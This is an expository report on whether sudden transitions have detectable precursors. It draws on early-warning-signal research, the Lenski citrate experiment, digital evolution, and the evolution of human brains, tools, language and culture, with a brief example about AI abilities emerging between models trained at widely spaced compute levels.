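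Observers may also be measuring the wrong variable, or a mixture of the right one and something else. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen study a measurement that combines the variable approaching its threshold with an unrelated variable whose fluctuations don't change. Their formula adds the two variances. As r falls from 1, the variance of the relevant variable alone has risen by 50% when r reaches 0.44. If nine tenths of the initial variance comes from the unrelated variable, the total doesn't rise by 50% until r is about 0.03, when there may be no time left to use the warning.

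### False alarms

Much of the evidence for early-warning signals comes from records of systems that collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows how this can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that normally stays at a healthy size but dies out if it drops below a minimum. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching the kind of threshold the signals are supposed to detect. In 266 runs, it collapsed by chance.

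Boettiger and Hastings then examined the period before each collapse, while the population was still above its minimum. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise in these runs than in a random sample of all runs. A population collapses by chance after a string of unlucky steps in the same direction. During these steps, each measurement resembles the previous one and the population moves unusually far from its average, which looks much like slow recovery.

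When they instead fitted a model of a system approaching a threshold, none of the 266 runs gave evidence that the system was approaching one. They don't claim that this method always avoids the problem. A more reliable solution is to repeat the experiment and include systems that are not expected to collapse.

The paper's title refers to the mistake of treating the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent as the chance that the suspect is innocent given that evidence. The equivalent mistake here is to assume that a signal which precedes most collapses is usually followed by one. Suppose 5% of systems will collapse, and a signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. Only about 17% of the systems with a signal will collapse.

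### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) study honeybee colonies that survived as well as ones that collapsed. They ask whether a threshold of the right type exists, whether available data could reveal its approach, and whether the signal would help predict a collapse.

At least in models of a colony, recovery slows near a threshold even when the outcome bends there without jumping. As foragers die faster, the size of a healthy colony shrinks continuously and reaches zero at a critical death rate.

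The researchers concluded that detecting the warning signals takes longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. They simulated colonies for up to 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, and the indicators reached statistical significance in these very long records. They also tried one-year records with measurements at intervals from a tenth of a day to 200 days.

Temperature records from real hives showed the expected trends, but these barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, though still only modestly. So the signals can be present but of little use, and a simple measure of the colony's present condition can be at least as informative.

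*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports a more favourable result for students who practised mathematics. Almost 77.8% of those with early signals later moved to a new state in which their grades changed greatly, so the paper counts most of the apparent false alarms as real changes in performance. This test is generous because the signals don't indicate whether a student will get better or worse. The 77.8% is also hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for students who had no early signal.

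Poor data can weaken warning signals in medicine too. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals to Identify Epidemic Emergence* (2025) makes this point about new outbreaks, where doctors can't always be sure which disease a patient has.

### Observations that are too far apart

All these methods need many observations of the same system, but someone who studies a series of separate systems, each much larger than the last, may have only one observation at each size.

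Suppose an AI ability goes from absent to complete within one doubling of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and each new model uses ten times as much compute as the last. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, successive models are log 10 = 1 apart, and the transition is log 2 ≈ 0.30 wide. If the transition's position is unrelated to the amounts of compute developers choose, a model will land inside it about 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, one model lacks the ability and the next has all of it.

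More generally, if the transition covers a factor of w and successive models differ by a larger factor g, the chance that a model lands inside the transition is ln w / ln g. If the transition takes one doubling, the chance is 63% when successive models differ by a factor of 3, and 15% for the 117-fold gap in parameters between GPT-2 and GPT-3 (if the doubling is in parameters). A model that lands inside may still land near the end, when little of the transition is left to predict. To be sure of getting two models inside a doubling of compute, developers would have to increase compute by no more than about 41% at a time.

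Wide gaps between measurements matter less if people can measure something that also changes outside the transition. If Fermi's team had measured only at layers 15 and 29 before doubling the pile to 58 layers, the doubling would have carried them past the threshold. But R²/A was 390 at layer 15 and 229 at layer 29, and a straight line through those two values reaches zero at about layer 49. Because the team knew what would happen when the ratio reached zero, two measurements would have been enough for a cautious builder to stop in time.

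People may also discover where the thresholds are in systems whose transitions they can observe repeatedly, such as lakes, according to Scheffer and colleagues (quoted in Kloor, 2009, *Just Before Collapse*). The first time a new kind of threshold is crossed, there are no earlier transitions to learn from.

### Five conditions for a threshold without visible precursors

Random shocks can cause a jump even when the underlying quantity doesn't change. When a change in that quantity pushes a system across a threshold, the jump comes without visible precursors only if five conditions hold. These conditions are this report's own summary of the cases above, not an established test.

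1. The outcome depends steeply on the underlying quantity. Otherwise the change is spread over a wide range, and people can watch it happen.
2. The outcome is near zero below the threshold. A system that already shows a tenth of the later effect is a precursor.
3. Nothing that people measure rises beforehand. Chicago Pile-1 produced negligible power below its threshold, but its neutron counts rose for dozens of layers. An equivalent sign that nobody measures would give no warning.
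4. Observations are far apart relative to the width of the transition. A tenfold gap between models can easily miss a change that takes one doubling, while a series of small steps would include several intermediate cases.
5. Nobody is directly working to improve that outcome. People who want a particular result usually test for it often and keep partial successes, which tends to make progress smoother. Fermi's team was trying to reach the threshold, and checked every night how close it was.

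## Do new abilities in evolution appear suddenly after long preparation?

A wild population can come close to a new ability while all its members look much as they did before, and nobody checks its progress every night the way Fermi's team checked its pile. Biologists have worked out how this can happen, and in a few laboratory cases they have gone back and looked for the preparation.

### Traits with a hidden scale

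In 1934, the geneticist Sewall Wright published a study of a simple case in guinea pigs, which normally have three toes on each hind foot but sometimes have a fourth. He concluded that several genes, along with conditions before birth such as the mother's age, each push an animal slightly towards or away from the extra toe, which grows only if their combined effect passes a cut-off. An all-or-nothing difference like this suggests a single gene, and the proportions among the grandchildren of a cross between a four-toed and a three-toed strain seemed to fit that explanation, but the results of further crosses did not.

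Geneticists now call this total the liability. The sum of many small effects tends to follow a bell curve, so the share of animals past the cut-off depends on how many standard deviations the population's average is from it.

| Average liability | Share of animals with the trait |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below the cut-off | 0.1% |
| 2 below | 2% |
| 1 below | 16% |
| At the cut-off | 50% |
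| 1 above | 84% |

Moving the population's average from 3 to 1 standard deviations below the threshold raises the share of animals with the trait by 16 percentage points, and moving it the same distance again raises the share by another 68. Each animal either has the trait or lacks it, but the share that has it follows a smooth, steep curve.

Whether anyone sees a precursor depends partly on how many animals they look at. If the average is 3 standard deviations below the cut-off, about 13 animals in a herd of 10,000 should have the trait, while a herd of 100 has an 87% chance of including none.

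Once a few animals show the trait, selection can spread it quickly. Suppose a large herd's average liability is 3 standard deviations below the threshold, and a breeder uses only animals with the trait as parents. The parents' average liability is about 3.3 standard deviations above the herd's. If half of the variation is inherited, their offspring average about 1.6 standard deviations above the old herd, and the share with the trait rises from 0.1% to roughly 9% in one generation. If the herd had been too small to contain any animals with the trait, the breeder could not have selected for it at all.

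Breeding is the only way to detect liability in animals that don't show the trait. Wright found that three-toed strains that looked alike produced different proportions of four-toed offspring when he crossed them with the same four-toed strain, so some were closer to the cut-off than others.

### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

Researchers have since observed a population gaining an ability in a laboratory experiment. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows about a hundredfold in 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The experiment has passed 75,000 generations, according to Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*.

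The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which keeps iron dissolved. *E. coli* can use citrate only when there is no oxygen, because when oxygen is present it doesn't make the protein that would carry citrate into the cell. Biologists use this limitation to help identify the species.

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that none of the twelve populations could eat the citrate for more than 30,000 generations. Then one population grew several times larger. Zachary Blount, a student of Lenski's, went back through the frozen samples to find out when the change had begun. According to National Geographic's *A new step in evolution* (2008), he found no citrate eaters up to generation 31,000, and at generation 31,500 they made up 0.5% of the population. They rose to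 19%, almost disappeared by generation 33,000, and then took over.

This could have been a single very rare mutation that might have happened at any time, in any of the populations, or earlier mutations might have made it possible. To find out which, Blount restarted evolution from samples frozen at different times. His dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011), reports no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 bacteria from the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, 13 of the 270 starting bacteria gave rise to 17 new citrate eaters, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

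So the ability needed preparation, and at least part of that preparation had happened some 11,000 generations before the first known citrate eaters. At 6.6 generations a day, that is about four and a half years.

### Preparation, appearance and refinement

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced the DNA of 29 bacteria from this population and divided its history into three stages they call potentiation, actualization and refinement.

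The ability appeared (actualization) through a copying error. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that can carry citrate, but the gene was off when oxygen was present. A cell duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which put a second copy of the gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

The new arrangement did surprisingly little by itself. When the researchers built one copy into a prepared cell, the cell's descendants did not begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. In the main experiment, the next transfer would have come long before then. The descendants still had an advantage of about 1% over otherwise identical bacteria, but nobody would have noticed a change in the flask.

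The difference became visible during refinement, as later citrate eaters gained more copies of the new arrangement, up to nine in a row in one case. When the researchers gave a prepared cell many copies at once, it switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew about as well as a citrate eater from generation 33,000. The large change in the population could therefore have come from more copies of an arrangement that already existed.

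The same test also shows that the preparation mattered. With the same many-copy DNA, the original ancestor could grow on citrate too, but poorly and after long delays. By the time the ability appeared, the population had split into three coexisting branches. Among the bacteria that the researchers replayed and could assign to a branch, 8 of 37 from the branch that later evolved the ability produced citrate eaters, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues infer that there were at least two preparatory mutations, one before the branches separated and another in the successful branch.

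In 2012, researchers knew of no outward trait that identified a prepared cell. They could find one only by growing enormous numbers of its descendants and waiting for a citrate eater to appear. Later work did find an outward effect, which was better growth on acetate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* traces part of the preparation to a mutation with this effect, and reports that the mutation also helped save the first weak citrate eaters from extinction. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, adaptation to acetate released by other cells probably changed the bacteria's metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful.

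Someone measuring growth on acetate could therefore have seen part of the preparation, but would have had no particular reason to connect it with citrate.

Competition inside the flask mattered too. Early in the experiment, mutations with large benefits were common, and a cell that gained a very slight advantage from citrate would probably have lost to a neighbour that had become much better at using glucose. As the bacteria adapted, mutations with large benefits became rarer, and weak citrate eaters could last long enough to improve. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the innovation depended on "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides."

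### The same ability in a few weeks

The long delay might reflect the experimental conditions more than the difficulty of evolving the ability. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, tested this by growing *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with only a little glucose or glycerol added. They obtained 46 independent mutants that could eat citrate. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and refinement took no more than 100.

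Most of these came from other strains, but six came from the same ancestral strain that Lenski used. All six appeared by day 63, in liquid with as much citrate as Lenski's and a small supplement of glucose or glycerol. The researchers moved these cultures to fresh liquid once a week, and each supplement supported about six generations of growth. In nine weeks, the cultures therefore went through only about 54 generations on the supplement, compared with some 31,000 in the long-term experiment.

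The mutations were of the same type that Lenski's group had found. They added copies of the transporter gene and placed a new switch beside it. Bacteria that lacked the gene never gained the ability. Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the rarity of the original event was "an artifact of the experimental conditions", and object to calling that event the origin of a new species or of new genetic information.

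The weekly schedule plausibly explains much of the difference. A weak citrate eater that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains almost nothing if the flask is diluted every 24 hours. With weekly transfers, it has several days to grow while its competitors can't.

However, the schedule can't explain the result of the replays, because Blount put bacteria from early and late samples through the same tests and only the later ones produced citrate eaters. Lenski's group still treats the ability as dependent on the population's history, and its work on acetate offers a mechanism. Two of the critics, Minnich and Hovde, continue the dispute in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), where they note that no further citrate eaters have arisen in the long-term experiment after another 20 years.

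The ancestor produced no cells with the ability among 8.4 trillion, yet it gained the ability within nine weeks in another laboratory. This is probably because Blount's count mainly detects cells that are one mutation away from having it. In the weekly cultures, a cell with a slight improvement could multiply until one of its many descendants had the next one. If so, both groups are partly right. The ability took more than one step, and those steps could take weeks or decades, depending on whether each one helped the cells multiply.

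This makes the citrate case a weaker precedent for a long, unnoticed build-up than it is often taken to be. The build-up took thousands of generations because very little in the flask favoured it. That also made it hard to notice, since mutations that spread because of their effect on glucose or acetate use don't look like progress towards eating citrate.

### Programs that evolved a difficult function

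Lenski and colleagues had tested the effect of rewarding intermediate steps more directly in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They used Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that a program copies its instructions one at a time, and an error replaces an instruction with a random one. Programs compete for memory and processor time. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers can reward a program with extra processor time for performing tasks they choose, which lets it copy itself faster.

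The hardest task in the 2003 experiment was a function called EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had only one built-in logical operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it in the right arrangement.

In 50 populations the researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none. A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a billion. (None out of 50 doesn't mean that EQU was impossible without the other rewards. It is compatible with a chance of up to about 6% per population.)

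The researchers had a record of every ancestor, which no fossil collection can offer. The first programs that performed EQU differed by only one or two mutations from parents that could not perform it at all, so the last step was abrupt. But the new function depended on many earlier mutations, some of which had been harmful when they first appeared. No single simpler function was essential, since EQU still evolved in some populations when the researchers withheld the reward for any one of them.

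EQU would have seemed to appear suddenly to an observer who recorded only whether programs could perform it. If the observer had also recorded the simpler functions, they would have seen the successful populations become steadily more capable beforehand. They would still have had trouble predicting when EQU would evolve, or whether it would, because 27 of the 50 populations with the same rewards never evolved it.

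*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes the 2003 study as a test of selection for intermediate steps, and it is a nearly ideal test of that. It can't show how often natural selection favors such steps, because the researchers chose the rewards and chose simpler functions that were useful for building the harder one.

### Sudden change in the fossil record

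Biology's best-known theory of sudden change, punctuated equilibrium, is about much longer periods. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species in the fossil record change little for millions of years, and that most change in form happens quickly, when a small isolated population splits off and becomes a new species.

"Quickly" in geological terms can mean thousands or tens of thousands of years. Suppose a change takes 10,000 years and a series of rock layers preserves one good sample every 50,000 years. There is an 80% chance that no sample dates from the change, in which case the fossils show the old form followed directly by the new one. If the new species evolved somewhere else and later moved in, the local rocks would show an abrupt replacement even with perfect sampling.

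The same change would be too slow for anyone alive at the time to see. Suppose the animals' average size shifts steadily by five standard deviations over the 10,000 years, enough to make the old and new forms almost completely distinct. During a 40-year study, the average would shift by 0.02 standard deviations. To tell this from chance, a biologist would have to measure about 20,000 animals at the start and 20,000 at the end.

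If Eldredge and Gould are right about the pattern, a long period without visible change is a poor reason to expect more of the same, and a species' average rate of change is a poor guide to its rate at any given time. But their theory doesn't require a large jump between parents and offspring, and they don't claim that a small change in some underlying quantity set off a large one. The theory also mostly concerns the shapes of shells and bones. Eldredge's main example was a group of trilobites, extinct sea animals, whose species differed in the number of rows of lenses in their eyes. That is quite different from gaining a new ability, and changes in the bones of human ancestors need not reflect new abilities either.

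Fossils also can't show whether hidden preparation builds up during the quiet periods. If a species' shells stay the same for two million years, its genes could have been drifting towards a threshold, but the fossils would look the same if no such change were happening.

### Were the precursors absent or only hidden?

When researchers could examine the ancestors, they found precursors. Three-toed guinea pigs differed in their distance from the cut-off, bacteria that couldn't eat citrate differed in their chance of producing descendants that could, and the programs that led to EQU had usually performed simpler functions first. Jumps without any preparation may also happen in nature, but these experiments don't show one.

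The citrate case is the most informative about how hidden the precursors were. The frozen samples were close enough together to reveal them, with about 23 between the first prepared bacteria and the first citrate eaters, and three more by generation 33,000. But researchers had no reason to test them, although a biologist in 1988 could have put citrate use on a list of things to watch for. Citrate had been in the flasks since the first day, and textbooks already described *E. coli*'s inability to eat it.

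Routine tests of each frozen sample could have found citrate eaters at generation 31,500, when they were one cell in 200. This was 1,500 generations, or about seven and a half months, before they began to take over. The warning would have been ambiguous, because their share fell from 19% to almost nothing just before the takeover, and an observer might have concluded that they no longer threatened the other bacteria.

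Finding the preparation itself would have been much harder. Of the 189 replayed bacteria from generation 20,000 or later that the researchers could assign to a branch, only 12 produced a citrate eater, so someone who ran the same test on one picked at random would have had about a 6% chance of a positive result. They would also have had to test for the right ability. Blount knew which one to look for because the flask had already turned cloudy.

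## Was the human transition sudden, and on which measure?

We can't test *Homo erectus* for language the way Blount thawed his bacteria and tested them for citrate use. The evidence about human ancestors is mostly skulls and stone tools, with some ornaments from late in the story, and living apes offer clues about the starting point. These records show different patterns of change over time, so people who disagree about whether the change was sudden may be measuring different things.

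### Brain volume and neurons

The earliest hominins (members of the human branch after its split from the chimpanzees) had brains of around 350 ml, and *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 ml at its peak, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. That is a fourfold increase in about seven million years, or one doubling every 3.3 million years. The average gain was about 0.004 ml per generation, assuming generations of 25 years.

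Researchers disagree about how steady this growth was. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew relative to body size within each species, and faster in more recent species. The study repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates and relationships. Its findings contradict the view that brain size followed punctuated equilibrium. However, the method fits a trend line to each species, which would smooth over a short burst of growth.

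In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined 14 earlier studies and grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years. He found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, paused until 0.7 million years ago, and grew again until about 10,000 years ago. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes the growth around 1.9 million years ago as a jump of 80%.

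Even this "jump" could have been very slow from one generation to the next. If it took the whole half million years of Gingerich's first growth phase, brains grew by about 0.003% per generation. Gingerich also estimates that the typical change between generations, in either direction, was 0.15 standard deviations, which is normal for animals that biologists study in the field today. A hundred such changes in the same direction would add up to 15 standard deviations, so most of them must have cancelled out. The rate of brain growth changed, perhaps more than once, but unusually fast evolution isn't needed to explain the record.

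Brain volume alone is a poor guide to what a hominin could do. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, which lived between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, about the size of a great ape's.

The number of neurons might be a better guide, but fossils don't preserve neurons. Among living species, humans have about 86 billion and gorillas about 30 billion, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from her research group, reports that the human brain has the expected mass for a primate with that many neurons, and the expected share of them in the cerebral cortex. This supports the claim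 that human ancestors stayed within one basic design, though cell counts can't show differences in wiring.

### Tools, symbols and population

Tools are closer to a record of ability. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make different types of stone tool. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that tools took 1 to 6 steps until about 1.8 million years ago, 4 to 7 until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 since then.

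Paige and Perreault compared hominin tools with the tools of living primates, stone tools made by modern people with no experience, and the results of striking stones at random. Hominin tools became significantly more complex than these only after about 600,000 years ago.

The maximum rose by one step between the first two periods, whose midpoints are 1.35 million years apart. At that rate, the next 11 steps would have taken about 15 million years, but they took no more than 600,000 years. This suggests a large change in growth rate, though the calculation is crude. The maximum depends on how many tools survive, and three long periods can't show whether the later rise was steady or happened in bursts.

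Beads, ochre and other symbolic objects appear later, turning up sporadically from as early as 300,000 years ago. Cave paintings, figurines and eyed needles become common around 50,000 years ago, according to *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development*. In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* that many of the behaviours archaeologists had taken as evidence of a revolution had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different places and times. The record looks abrupt in Europe partly because people arrived there with abilities that their ancestors had developed elsewhere.

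Geographic range seemed the most promising measure for comparing humans with earlier hominins, and it comes closest to showing a true jump. *Homo erectus* had already spread across much of the Old World, but reaching Australia required crossing open sea. Boats or rafts could improve for a long time without extending human range, until they were good enough to reach a new continent. Geography set that threshold, so the size of the jump is weak evidence of how much the travellers' abilities had changed.

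Population changed most sharply, and very late in human history. By rough estimates, a few million people were alive when farming began about 12,000 years ago. The population reached one billion around 1800 and passed eight billion in 2022. Brains did not get larger during this time, and may have shrunk slightly.

| Change | Shape of the record | Years | Generations of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
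| First growth phase in brain volume | Bend | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Maximum steps per stone tool, from 7 to 18 | Bend | Up to 600,000 | Up to 24,000 |
| Symbolic objects, from sporadic to common | Slow build-up, then a steep rise | About 250,000 | About 10,000 |
| Population, from one billion to eight billion | Bend | About 220 | About 9 |

Only the last of these was fast compared with a human life. When people say that humans suddenly left the other animals behind, they are often thinking of farms, cities and spacecraft, which all came after the brain had stopped growing. An explanation of the human transition therefore has to account for the long delay between the brain's growth and these achievements, as well as the size of the effect.

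### A larger general capacity

One explanation fits the argument from thresholds closely. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi reject the idea that humans have a special mental component for language, tools or social life. They think human brains can store more information per unit of time and pass more of it between systems such as memory and learning, and that these differences of degree produce differences in kind.

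Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABAB. Somebody who can remember only three items retains at most ABA, which doesn't show that AB repeats. Remembering a fourth item lets the learner see the pattern and apply it to CDCD. Cantlon and Piantadosi checked this with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that produces a given sequence. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner can only memorise. Useful rules begin to appear once memory holds more than four or five items.

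Apes and monkeys do seem to be limited in this way. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy at picking the odd one out of three objects, while children aged three to five took 203. When remembering a series of locations, baboons consistently did better than chance only with three or four items, while humans did so with up to six.

A particularly close comparison is between a bonobo and a child who learned language under similar conditions from the age of three months. During nine months of tests around the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could distinguish a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but he had trouble with requests that required holding more items in mind, such as giving somebody both the peas and the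 sweet potatoes.

The evidence doesn't fit neatly with a single cut-off that separates humans from all other animals. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as humans, which should be enough memory to find some patterns. Chimpanzees who have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can also solve problems about relations between relations, which some researchers had thought only humans could do. Cantlon and Piantadosi expect such partial successes. But if other animals already have some of each supposedly human ability, these partial abilities are precursors, and a theory of the transition needs to explain the size of the remaining gap.

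Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem that a computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. This is a real threshold, but it concerns how memory grows with input length. A brain has a fixed amount of memory at any given time, so the theorem can't show that chimpanzee and human brains fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

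The timing of brain growth is also a problem. If capacity tracks brain size, the growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago should have had a noticeable effect, but the most complex tools went from six steps to only seven. The second phase of growth fits better, since it began about 100,000 years before tools started to become much more complex.

### One late mutation for language

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his colleague Robert Berwick have proposed a much more abrupt change. Their theory centres on an operation called Merge, which joins two units of language into a new unit that can be joined to others. A speaker can use it to build "ate marshmallows", then "Wendy ate marshmallows", and so on without limit. They hold that Merge has no smaller parts, so an individual either has it or lacks it, and that a single mutation produced it.

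*Language evolution and complexity considerations* disputes Berwick and Chomsky's theory that language arose from a single mutation. As the paper explains, they accept that symbolic behaviour exploded between the appearance of modern human anatomy and a single migration out of Africa. They argue that this left too little time for several mutations, so there must have been only one. If the archaeological record shows a slow build-up instead, much of the reason for requiring a single mutation disappears.

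Defenders of a sudden transition can reply that beads, pigments and communication aren't language. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* argues that the evolution of communication therefore can't explain how syntax works. On this view, gradual improvements in animal calls or gestures wouldn't show that Merge came in stages.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, accepted most of these assumptions for the sake of argument and calculated how likely the single mutation was. The window was about 100,000 years, and the effective population (the size of a randomly mating population that would evolve in the same way) was at most 10,000 to 15,000.

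A new mutation has to occur and then spread to everyone. Suppose its carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as other people. In a population of this size, their formula for the chance that a single new copy spreads to everyone is approximately

P = 1 − exp(−2s / (2 + s)).

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring (s = 1) has a 49% chance of spreading, compared with only 9% for one that raises the number by 10%, so spreading is no obstacle to the single mutation.

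The model assumes that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a benefit of at least s is exp(−s/m), where m is the average benefit. With the paper's value of m = 1/30, only about one helpful mutation in 11 trillion doubles the number of offspring, so such a mutation is very unlikely to arise. By the same formulas, it takes about 16 successive mutations on average to reach the same total benefit. The simulations usually included at least one mutation with a benefit between 10% and 40%, so evolution in the model is gradual but includes some fairly big steps.

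The odds depend heavily on m, and the only suitable data de Boer and colleagues could find came from a virus. They chose a value more favourable to large mutations than those data suggested, but nobody knows how well viruses represent humans here. If the average benefit in human ancestors were 1/10, the chance would be about one in 22,000, which is still small but some 500 million times larger than their estimate.

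Their result is also compatible with a sudden last step. They assume that each mutation adds its own benefit, but in Lenski's experiments with digital organisms, a function could be absent in the parent and complete in the offspring after a long series of earlier changes. Syntax could have evolved in a similar way. In that case, earlier hominins would have had many of the necessary parts, and the last mutation alone would not explain much.

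### Culture that builds on itself

Other explanations hold that the important change was in how people interacted rather than in individual minds. Many animals learn from one another, and chimpanzees keep up simple traditions, but humans improve what they inherit and pass on the improved version. Through this process, called cumulative culture, later generations know things no individual could have invented alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, citing stone tools that are hard to learn to make by watching and stone points glued to wooden handles. These dates agree fairly well with the rise in Paige and Perreault's step counts.

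A simple model shows how a small change in learning could have had a large effect. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of the previous generation's skills and invents new ones equal to a fraction a of those skills. The number of skills is then multiplied by f + a in every generation, just as the number of neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction is multiplied by k.

Let f be 0.95, so that 5% of skills disappear in each generation, and start with 100 skills.

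| New skills per existing skill (a) | Multiplied by | Skills after 100 generations | Skills after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 37 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 1.01 | 270 | About 14,500 |

The difference between 0.04 and 0.06 would be almost impossible to notice in one generation. A group with 100 skills would lose five and gain either four or six. Raising f from 0.94 to 0.96 while a stays at 0.05 has the same effect.

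The threshold exists only because inventions in the model build on earlier ones. If each generation instead invents five skills regardless of how many it already has, the stock settles at 5/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of skills each generation copies from the last. That is 100 skills at f = 0.95, 125 at 0.96 and 500 at 0.99. Better copying still increases the stock a great deal, but no value of f turns slow loss into unlimited growth.

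Even when inventions build on one another, growth can't continue for long at the rate in the table. At 1% per generation, skills double about every 70 generations, so they would double more than 340 times in 600,000 years. The most complex tools went from 7 steps to 18 in that time, which is less than one and a half doublings. Steps per tool are not the same as the number of skills, but the mismatch is far too large to be explained by that difference, so something must have held the growth back.

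Growth may be limited by the time available for learning. Suppose that f falls by 0.01 each time the stock of skills doubles, because there is more to learn. The stock then stops growing after one doubling in a group with a = 0.06, and after three in a group with a = 0.08. Small differences in learning still have a large effect on the stock, but there is no longer a sharp threshold, and further growth requires something like teaching, specialisation or writing to raise f again. This version seems closer to the archaeological record, which has long periods of little change.

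Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a more detailed model and found that accurate copying mattered most, combining existing traits came next, and inventing completely new ones hardly mattered. The simple model above can't test this ranking because it adds copying and invention together.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a model in which brains and culture evolve together, with an explicit threshold for how accurately individuals copy one another. If most individuals already learn from others, large brains and social learning evolve under many conditions once copying accuracy exceeds 85%. If most start out learning alone, which the paper considers more plausible, accuracy has to be nearly 100%. Copying is of little use when others know little worth copying, so a species may have to get through a stage in which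 better social learning isn't yet an advantage.

Laboratory experiments give some support to these models. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which chains of people passed on methods for making things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. But the participants were modern humans, whose brains may differ from those of early hominins in ways that affect whether improvements accumulate.

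### Did population size make the difference?

If larger groups keep and improve skills better, a growing population could cross a threshold with no change in anybody's brain. In a model that Joseph Henrich published in 2004, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but in a large group somebody is likely to do better by luck or insight. The average skill changes in each generation by

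−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is the typical loss in copying, β measures how much learners vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is eight times β, skill declines in groups with fewer than about 1,670 learners and improves in larger ones.

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmania seems to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut it off from Australia. In 2009, Adam Powell and colleagues used a related model to explain why the Upper Palaeolithic, the period of abundant art and specialised tools, began at different times in different regions.

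Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both applications in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They conclude that no data show modern behaviour emerging during a period of population growth, and that the Tasmanian record doesn't match the models' predictions, as reported in Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016).

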